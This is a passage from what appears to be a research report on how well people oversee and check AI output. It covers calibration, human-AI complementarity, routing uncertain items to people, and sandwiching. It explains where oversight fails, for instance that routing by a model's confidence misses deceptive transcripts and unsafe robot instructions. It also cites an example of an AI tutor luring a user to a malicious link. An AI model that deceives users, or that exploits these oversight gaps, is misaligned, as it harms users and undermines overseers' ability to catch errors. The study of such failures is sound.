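barely higher than before. If only 10% of the faulty functions pass, the same calculation gives 98%. The engineer sees a pass in both cases. If she then states 95% confidence, she is 13 points too high after the weak check and slightly too low after the strong one.

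This explanation fits the failures that Dissanayake and colleagues recorded, though they did not assign people to better or worse checks. Their study shows where oversight failed, but not whether people would be less confident if they knew how little their checks could reveal. It also used short tasks with planted defects, and real projects would probably offer more ways to check the wrong thing.

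### Attempts to improve calibration

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues narrowed both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap by rewording the models' explanations to match the models' internal confidence. Because this method conveys only that confidence, readers get no warning when a model is wrong with high confidence.

Feedback has mixed results. In Li and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's than that of participants without feedback, and the shift was no longer detectable once they worked alone again. Li and colleagues did not report whether feedback improved ECE, and overseers of difficult work rarely get reliable feedback after each decision.

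Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* got feedback once, between the two rounds, on how their first three solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to carry out extra checks, but they were better at recognising a defect. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed (from 4.17 to 4.09), so any improvement in calibration came from better work rather than more realistic ratings. The study had no group without feedback, so practice could also explain the gain.

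A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence about how quickly vigilance fades.

Paying for accuracy did not remove overconfidence. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, people with AI were promised a bonus but still overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, compared with 3.5 points in the first study, which had no bonus. The two studies had different participants and the bonus was only £0.50, so a larger reward might still help.

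Other methods try to change how people think about their own judgement. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that feedback, reflection and training against specific biases can improve human calibration in general. Koch describes a study by von Zahn and colleagues in which people assessed themselves and delegated better when explanations made clear how human and model reasoning differed. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving people feedback on their own thinking led them to hand less of it over to language models. Handing over less does not guarantee better calibration, since people can be just as overconfident in their own work.

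Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could show what a passed check establishes and list the requirements it leaves untested. Such a tool would address the most common failure in their study, but they have not tested one. A fair test would measure reviewers' confidence in both correct and faulty code, because a warning that makes them doubt all code equally would lower their confidence without helping them find the errors.

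## Do people and AI together judge better than either alone?

On average, people and AI together judge worse than the better of the two would alone, though they usually judge better than people without AI. The pair can outperform both, which is called complementarity, only if the person and the AI make different mistakes and there is some way to tell which of them to believe when they disagree.

### Different mistakes, and a way to choose

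In the knee-scan study described earlier, radiologists made a diagnosis, saw one from a simulated AI system, and then gave a final diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues give counts for 1,548 diagnoses:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist right at first** | 958 | 223 |
| **Radiologist wrong at first** | 284 | 83 |

At least one of the two, the person or the AI, was right 95% of the time, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right that often. The final diagnoses were right only 77% of the time.

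The loss came from the 507 disagreements. The radiologists kept their own diagnosis in 440 of them and were right in only 202. They switched to the AI's in the other 67 and were right in 46.

Campagner and colleagues prove that, if nobody changes an answer on which the person and the AI agree, two conditions determine whether the pair judges better than either alone. The pair is better than the AI if the person is right more often than not when the final answer follows the person against the AI. It is better than the person if the AI is right more often than not when the final answer follows the AI against the person. The reviewer in our earlier example meets both conditions, but the radiologists failed the first. If people sometimes abandon answers on which both agreed, each of these gains must also outweigh any net harm from those changes.

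The same paper covers seven sets of clinical data. The last two columns below follow from its counts:

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final answer | Disagreements where doctors kept their answer | Right when they kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% | 39% |
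| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% | 83% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% | 79% |

Doctors working with the AI were more accurate than either alone in the last three tasks, where the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, but in none of the first four, where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the counts suggest that doctors in those four tasks fell short of the AI mainly because they rejected its right answers. When the AI was wrong, they gave up only 9% to 15% of their own right answers. All the doctors had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less willing to switch.

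### One person and one machine

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much combining human and AI judgments helps when the two make different mistakes. The study had 145 people and five image classifiers label distorted photographs of 16 kinds of object. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Neither group saw the other's answers, and a statistical model then combined the answers from both.

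The model estimates the correlation $\rho$ between two parties' scores for a label, once the true label is taken into account. It was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, but about 0.7 for two people or two machines. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be how strongly each party's scores favour the true label, and $\sigma$ the noise in those scores. If the noise is the same for both parties, the strength of the combined evidence is

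$$r = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_1^2 + a_2^2 - 2\rho a_1 a_2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

and the pair's accuracy rises with $r$. If each party alone has a strength of 1, two people with a correlation of 0.7 have a combined strength of 1.08, while a person and a machine with a correlation of 0.4 have 1.20. The machine therefore adds more than twice as much as a second person of the same ability.

Steyvers and colleagues use a stricter standard of complementarity than usual, requiring a mixed pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. With the correlations above, the formula implies that a mixed pair beats two of the stronger kind only if the weaker party has at least about 79% of the stronger party's strength. In Steyvers and colleagues' data, too, mixed pairs met the standard only when people and machines were similarly accurate.

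The usual standard is easier to meet when an ideal formula combines the two judgments. The combined strength $r$ is then never lower than the stronger party's, because the formula can give a useless partner no weight. People who weigh advice in their heads have no such guarantee, as the radiologists' results show.

Confidence helped settle disagreements. On the most distorted images, combining only the labels gave 63.6% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 68.6% with people's confidence added, 70.7% with the machines' confidence added instead, and 72.2% with both.

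### Shared mistakes

Language models may share more of people's mistakes than these image classifiers did. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with forecasts from the GPT-5 family. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some of the 0.96 correlation may reflect chance. When an event that both people and models thought unlikely happens, both are wrong by a similar amount, even if they reasoned differently.

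Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors less like people's. Most had little effect. A prompt for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the social science experiments. Even on those experiments, combining the forecasts cut the mean squared error by only about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

Their theory explains why shared errors are a particular problem for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. If she knew exactly how its answers related to the truth, she could benefit from any new information in them. Suppose she knows only that its answers have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth. She can then construct a rule that is sure to improve on her own judgement if her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated,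 she needs a better AI, or must be less accurate herself, to get the same guarantee. Overseers are often in this position, because they can easily collect a model's answers but have trouble finding out which are right.

People may also fail to notice the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own when it is not, the same double counting that distorted the Bayesian formula's probabilities earlier. In the model, complementarity is possible only if the overlap is small enough. The AI must be good enough for its help to outweigh her misuse of it, but not so good that it would do better without her. This range narrows as their knowledge overlaps more.

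### What the average experiment found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Since some experiments measured accuracy and others speed or quality, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' $g$:

$$g = J \times \frac{\text{pair's average score} - \text{baseline's average score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

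The factor $J$ is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. A positive $g$ means the pair did better than the baseline.

The average pair scored higher than people alone ($g$ = 0.64, or 6.4 points on the imaginary test) but lower than the better of the person and the AI ($g$ = −0.23, or 2.3 points). The second comparison is slightly unfair to the pair, because choosing the higher of two measured averages favours whichever party was lucky in that experiment.

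Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore built a system of AI agents that searches for new experiments on generative AI, extracts their results and updates the averages. By 26 October 2026, the agents had screened 15,495 records and included 420 papers. The table compares the two analyses, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

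| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Results behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

The studies hardly overlap, so the repeated pattern is good evidence that generative AI did not by itself remove the problem. The evidence that the losses have grown is weak, because the confidence intervals overlap and the experiments used different tasks.

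The −0.35 also comes from far less data than the 0.53. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, compared with 451 that allowed a comparison with people alone, and the 54 may be unusual in other ways. The other experiments can show that AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI. Without the eight experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers, the −0.35 shrinks to −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

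The results behind both averages also varied widely. In AutoAnalysis, sampling error explained less than 10% of the variation between results, so −0.35 is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

The automated extraction may have introduced errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and so did an AI model from a different developer. The second model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose figures it checked. These audits are small, and two models can make the same mistake. AutoAnalysis also excludes work that has not been peer-reviewed, so most of the AI systems in it are probably well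 behind today's best.

### When pairs did better

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the pair's relative performance depended most on whether the people or the AI were better alone. When the people were better, the pair beat both, with a $g$ of 0.46 relative to the people alone. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with a $g$ of −0.54.

Two experiments with the same design, both using an AI that was right 73% of the time, show the contrast. In one, people classifying bird images were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In the other, which used the fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier, people were much less accurate than the AI, and the pair did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The clinical data fit this explanation, since doctors who kept their own answers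 were usually right only in the tasks where doctors were more accurate than the AI.

The type of task also mattered. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the pair did worse than the better party on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options ($g$ = −0.27), and better on tasks such as writing or making images ($g$ = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, as it came from only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. In AutoAnalysis, the AI's advantage over people was mostly in decisions, and the two performed similarly on creative tasks.

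Dividing the work may help because each party can do what it does better. For example, an AI could check a report's arithmetic while a person judges whether the experiment was worth running. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was very uncertain. AutoAnalysis found better results with some division of labour, both against people alone (*p* = 0.005) and against the better party (*p* = 0.031). However, Vaccaro and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory. They tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

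The evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 study, but in AutoAnalysis they were associated with larger gains over people alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, offers a possible reason. Pairs tended to outperform both the person and the AI alone when people received explanations and also learned whether their answers were right. Explanations without this feedback were associated with losses. Overseers rarely get such feedback, so they may gain little from explanations.

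### Adding people to better machines

A person can add something to a machine that is better at the task. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* using BrainBench, where the task is to tell the real summary of a neuroscience study from a copy with altered results. They used 503 judgements by 171 neuroscience experts, who were right about 70% of the time, and three Llama 2 models, which were slightly more accurate.

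People and models answered separately, and a formula combined their answers. For one person and one model, the probability that the first summary is the real one is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_H x_H + \beta_M x_M)}}$$

where $x_H$ and $x_M$ are the confidence of the person and the model, with a plus sign if they chose the first summary and a minus sign if they chose the second. The weights $\beta$ come from questions with known answers.

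Suppose $\beta_0$ is 0, the expert's weight is 0.5 and the model's is 0.8. The expert chooses the first summary with a confidence of 3, and the model chooses the second with a confidence of 1. The sum is 0.5 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.7, so $p$ is 67% and the combined answer is the expert's. If the expert's confidence were only 1, $p$ would be 43% and the combined answer would be the model's.

Adding an expert improved all seven possible teams of models, from single models to all three together. An expert and a model also did better than two models. When Yáñez and colleagues treated every answer as equally confident, adding an expert no longer reliably helped. This makes sense for a team of two, because without confidence (and with $\beta_0$ at 0) the formula always follows the member with the larger weight when the two disagree. On the distorted photographs from the 2022 study, however, removing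 confidence did not hurt the mixed teams.

Yáñez and colleagues say that the method needs well-calibrated confidence, by which they mean that more confident answers are right more often. In this report's terms, that is closer to discrimination than to calibration. The confidence scale can be too high or too low overall, because the fitted weights can correct for that. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Yáñez and colleagues report that the experts were right 63% of the time at low confidence, 67% at moderate confidence and 82% at high confidence. The formula could therefore give the experts more influence when they were more likely to be right.

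The researchers deliberately left out the models that score highest on BrainBench and chose questions on which the gap between people and machines was smaller. They note that a much better model would leave less room for people to help, and that a model that is never wrong would leave none. The experts never saw the models' answers, so the experiment shows that they had useful information to add, but not that they would have used it well if they had made the final decision themselves.

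### What the averages mean for oversight

An overseer usually makes a decision, such as whether to approve a piece of work, and the model is often better at the task than she is. In the 2024 meta-analysis, both conditions were associated with the human-AI pair performing worse than the better of the two alone. A developer therefore can't assume that giving a person the final say will make a strong model's output more accurate. The average results do support giving AI help to overseers who would otherwise work alone.

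In most of these experiments, the AI advised a person on a question that the person also answered. Checking an AI's finished work is a different task, and experiments that test it directly are better evidence about oversight.

Average performance can also fail to reflect the main reason for keeping a person involved. Suppose a model makes 40 errors in 1,000 decisions, two causing 100 units of harm each and the rest one unit each. With a human reviewer, there are 60 errors, each causing one unit of harm. Accuracy falls from 96% to 94%, but total harm falls from 238 units to 60. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about medicine and bail decisions, where a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

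Finally, both meta-analyses measure performance, not how confident people were in their final answers. By that measure, our reviewer and her model would be a success because the pair was more accurate than either alone, even though she was overconfident in her final answers by 13 points.

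## Can people and AI together check AI output better than AI alone?

People and AI together can check AI output better than AI alone, but the clearest demonstration covers only one task, checking the facts in single sentences. Two later studies tried similar methods on a wider range of tasks and found little or no improvement. Rishub Jain worked on all three studies. The differences between them help explain when adding people improves on AI alone.

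### An early test with code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it, with or without CriticGPT's comments to start from. CriticGPT alone caught many more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did alone, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

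Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented problems. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms rather than by finding bugs the model had missed.

Whether this counts as complementarity depends on the measure. McAleese and colleagues say the pair did better than the model could alone, because a critic that writes longer reviews catches more bugs but also invents more. Jain and colleagues say the pair did no better than the AI alone. For an overseer worried about missed errors, the number of bugs caught matters more, and people added little on that measure.

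### Sending uncertain sentences to people

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority label as correct. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. In the first round, 475 paid participants without special training in fact-checking did the same task using ordinary online research.

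The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual participants were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five of them was right on 80.6% (an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%).

Under the routing rule described earlier, the participants' majority vote replaced the AI's verdict on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences and the majority vote on 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. This raised accuracy over all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%.

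The gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.012), but the researchers picked 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these same sentences, so a threshold chosen in advance might do slightly worse. Other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the whole gain probably didn't come from one lucky choice.

### Evidence without the verdict

The next question was whether AI assistance could make people more accurate on the uncertain sentences. This is a hard test, because the assistant was less accurate than the people it was helping. Jain and colleagues split participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows three of the groups, with accuracy for individual participants on the 280 sentences:

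| What participants saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure follows from the other two in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.)

Showing people the evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict was the only form of assistance that clearly raised overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023). It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when the AI was wrong. People also over-relied on the AI when they saw its overall verdict together with its confidence. The evidence of harm from showing the verdict alone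 was weaker.

One group saw two outputs from the AI arguing for opposite verdicts. This did not cause over-reliance, but it did not raise accuracy either. The two outputs together were twice as long as any other form of assistance, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

Evidence may work better because a quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and a person who sees only the quotation still has to decide what it shows. Financial incentives did not have the same effect. In a separate test, participants who saw the reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them even though they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

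### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues combined assistance with routing by collecting more ratings from people who saw the evidence. The raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may not be due entirely to the evidence. The 89.3% came from the first round, before participants had practised on these studies, but anyone from the earlier rounds could join the one that produced the 91.3%. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

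A third round made a fairer comparison, because all its groups worked at the same time and came from the same, by then more practised, pool. Individual participants without assistance were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. With routing at the same threshold, majority votes gave these results:

| What practised participants saw | Accuracy of the routed system |
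|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 90.5% |
| The AI's full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The evidence now added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The full output lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004). These figures come from fewer ratings per sentence than the 91.3% figure, so they are best compared with each other.

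Routing beat the AI alone with both new and practised participants, but evidence helped only before people had much practice. Professional overseers would presumably get plenty of practice, so a developer should not assume that assistance that helps newcomers will also help professionals.

### A wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* extended the approach to 1,886 items from nine sources, including factual questions, expert science questions, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini answered each item twenty times, and 420 people provided the unassisted human answers. The researchers dropped one source from the routing experiments because the AI was right on 98.3% of its items. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing rules and tested them on the other 952.

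GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test items and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone, or about four more right answers out of 952. The study was too small to establish such a gain. The researchers estimate its statistical power at 5.4%, meaning that a true gain of 0.4 points would produce a statistically significant result about one time in twenty, barely more often than if there were no gain.

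Routing items to people also had less potential to help, because people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items. Even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's low confidence also didn't predict where people would do better. On the 122 test items where the AI's confidence was especially low, the human majority was right 35.2% of the time and the AI 37.7%. In the fact-checking study, people had been ahead by 11 points on the uncertain sentences.

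The study also tested two kinds of assistance on these 122 items. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because people adopted right answers. It rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The paper calls this pattern over-reliance. But on the items the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers did no worse than people who worked alone, so the harm was milder than in the fact-checking study.

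In the second, GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller ones, people answered those where its confidence was low, and the model combined the answers. This helped with factual questions and long stories, but the final answer was wrong on all 17 deception items. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

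### Opportunity and the ideal router

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, focused on tasks that resemble oversight. They assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets, with questions such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people as the human answer. The AI answers came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

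They also defined how much a pair could gain. With $H$ for the human answer, $A$ for the AI's answer and $Y$ for the true one, the opportunity $\Omega$ and the risk $R$ are

$$\Omega = P(H = Y,\ A \neq Y) \qquad R = P(H \neq Y,\ A = Y)$$

The opportunity is the share of all items on which using the human answer would correct an AI error. The risk is the share on which it would replace a right AI answer with a wrong one. An ideal router always picks a right answer if either party has one, so its accuracy is

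$$P(A = Y) + \Omega$$

and its gain over the better of the two parties is the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$.

In the example of 1,000 two-option questions, the reviewer's first answer was right on 125 of the questions the model got wrong and wrong on 225 of those it got right. The opportunity is therefore 12.5% and the risk 22.5%. An ideal router would be right on 90.5% of the questions (78% + 12.5%), while the reviewer's final answers were right on 79%.

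In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and unassisted people on 62.5%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5% (the risk). An ideal router, which always picks the right answer when either has it, would have reached 78.0%. The figures for Gemini were similar. Pairing a model with people had more potential than pairing the two models, because the models' errors overlapped more.

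These figures are probably optimistic for oversight in general. The researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time, since a nearly perfect AI leaves people little to correct. For example, they rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because accuracy was already 95.8%.

The opportunity also includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 65% of yes-or-no questions correctly and we pair it with a coin. The coin will be right on about half of the model's errors, so the opportunity is 17.5% and the ideal router reaches 82.5%. No real router could achieve this, because nothing distinguishes the coin's right answers from its wrong ones. On two of the datasets, one about deception and one about which of two replies a user preferred, people were right slightly less than half the time, so much of the apparent opportunity there may be luck.

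### Fewer corrections with assistance

Shi and colleagues tested adapted versions of the two earlier kinds of assistance. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's confidence. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those answers.

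| | Three candidates, compared with Sonnet | Smaller questions, compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Human accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Human accuracy where the model was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

With assistance, overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. (The second row is the correction rate if the human answer is final.) For Sonnet, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so even an ideal router would have reached only about 72.5% accuracy with assisted people, compared with 78.0% with unassisted people.

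In one conversation, an assistant answered a question about eating disorders as if the user were male, then told the user that it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted people correctly called this deceptive. Of the three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers, two chose "no", which Sonnet had ranked first, although they could not see the ranking.

When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% of the time on the reply-preference dataset. They would have done better choosing at random. Hiding the ranking and the confidence was not enough to prevent over-reliance, perhaps because the reasons for the wrong answer were more persuasive.

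With the second method, people had little to work out for themselves. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the assisted and unassisted groups may have differed in other ways. But a difference in ability alone would not easily explain why assisted people did better than unassisted people when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. Copying the model would produce that pattern, which appeared with both methods.

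The researchers also describe two faults they found and corrected. At first, the unassisted group had about seven ratings per item on one dataset and the assisted groups about three, which made the unassisted votes look better. On another dataset, a formatting rule silently discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers but only 0.08% of the answers from people assisted with smaller questions, which made that form of assistance look better. Similar faults could easily go unnoticed in other studies that compare assisted and unassisted people.

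### Why better calibration did not fix routing

A good router could still have used the corrections that people did offer. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and human-AI pairing. For each, they counted only the routing rule that did best on the test items, which biases the result upward. Even so, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. Some rules did slightly better when the researchers pooled all the tasks. The best rule for Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy on the 3,163 test items from 67.0% to 68.0%, but an ideal router would have reached 79.1%.

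Rescaling the models' confidence lowered their calibration error but did little to improve routing, because it did not change which answers had higher confidence than others. In the extreme case, every answer has the same confidence, like the engineer's flat 74%. The calibration error can then be zero, but a router can only send all the answers to people or none of them.

Something close to this happened on the deception items in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. One confidence measure was how often GPT-5-mini's repeated answers agreed. Rescaling it cut the ECE from 0.255 to 0.052, but the AUROC stayed at 0.51, almost exactly chance. None of the study's 39 original and rescaled confidence measures did much better on these items. The rescaled confidence matched how often the model was right overall but did not help identify which verdicts were wrong.

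In Shi and colleagues' study, the models' stated confidence was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, compared with 0.64 for agreement among the three people. Rescaling appeared to improve calibration, but this was partly an effect of averaging across tasks. The ECE after rescaling was 0.04 to 0.09 for all the tasks together, but still 0.14 to 0.18 within a single dataset. This is the reference class problem again, because a threshold that suits the average task can be wrong in one direction for factual questions and in the other for deception.

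A model's confidence also doesn't directly show whether a person would do better. The researchers looked at items on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on the cultural questions in this group, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. On a set of reasoning puzzles, people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times. Low agreement among Sonnet's answers was therefore a good reason to ask a person about the cultural questions, but a bad reason to ask one about the puzzles.

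The errors that matter most for safety were often consistent across the model's answers. On 39 test items with unsafe instructions to the household robot, people correctly refused but all five of Sonnet's answers accepted. A router that relies on agreement among a model's answers will never send such items to a person. Three of the routing methods each missed about 59% of the useful human corrections on the datasets about deception and unsafe actions, but only 3% to 4% of those on the other datasets.

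Assistance can also distort people's confidence. People who worked through Gemini's smaller questions reported higher confidence, so a rule that favoured the more confident party chose their answers more often. The system using this rule was 0.5 points less accurate with assisted people than with unassisted people, although this difference could be due to chance.

### What the fact-checking study had in its favour

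The table compares the three studies. The last column uses Sonnet and the test items only, so its figures differ slightly from those for all 3,957 items.

| | Jain and colleagues | *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items tested | 1,918 | 952 | 3,163 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| Unassisted human vote | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
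| Best routing with unassisted people | 89.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |
| Ideal router | Not reported | About 78% | 79.1% |
| Routing rules set on separate data | No | Yes | Yes |

The fact-checking study's advantage was that the AI's confidence did a good job of separating the sentences it got right from those it got wrong, though people came closer to the AI's overall accuracy in at least one other study. The AI was right about 92% of the time above the confidence threshold and 60.5% of the time below it. People's accuracy also fell on the uncertain sentences, but much less than the AI's, so the router could find a group of sentences on which people were clearly better.

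The study also had only one kind of task, so a given confidence level meant roughly the same thing throughout. People could look up the facts, which gave them a source of information independent of the AI's reasoning. The evidence-only assistant suited this task well because people can check a quotation from a website. People judging a transcript of a deceptive assistant may have nothing comparable to look up.

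The later studies support this explanation, because routing helped with factual questions in them too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, routing raised accuracy on a set of search questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, a gain of only three questions out of 180. On a similar set of 240, Shi and colleagues found that the best rule raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. Gemini was already at 89.2% and gained almost nothing.

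The results may differ partly because only the fact-checking study reported its result on the same data used to choose its threshold. All three studies also used lay participants and models weaker than today's best. Experts might find more errors, but stronger models would leave fewer for them to find.

None of the three reports how well calibrated the routed system's final verdicts were. Jain and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence on a four-point scale but did not analyse the ratings. Their accuracy figures still show why the source of a verdict matters. In the first round, the AI's verdicts were right about 92% of the time and the human vote's verdicts 71% of the time. Someone who knew only that the system was right 89% of the time would be 18 points too confident in the human verdicts, which covered the sentences that were hardest for the AI.

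## Can non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do?

Non-experts can get better answers with help from a model that knows more than they do, but no method has reliably made them both more accurate and better calibrated. In the fact-checking studies, people could at least look up a quotation when they doubted the AI, but oversight is harder when the overseer lacks the expertise to interpret what she finds.

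### Sandwiching

To find out whether non-experts supervised a model well, somebody has to know the right answers. But the method must eventually work on questions that nobody can answer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way round this problem called sandwiching. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, the design has five steps:

1. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, and does not reliably do what people want.
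2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it, retrain it or use other tools, but they may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written.
3. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well.
4. Experts grade the result.
5. The researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment. They aim for a method that works at the first attempt, before any expert has given feedback.

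For example, people with no medical training would try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting doctors or textbooks. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay the same and rest on consistent evidence. Doctors would then grade the advice.

The third step depends on calibration. Non-experts who are too easily convinced will stop early and hand over a bad model, and in real use no expert would be there to catch the mistake. A full sandwiching experiment therefore tests both how good the model's answers become and how far people can trust their own confidence.

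### The first experiment

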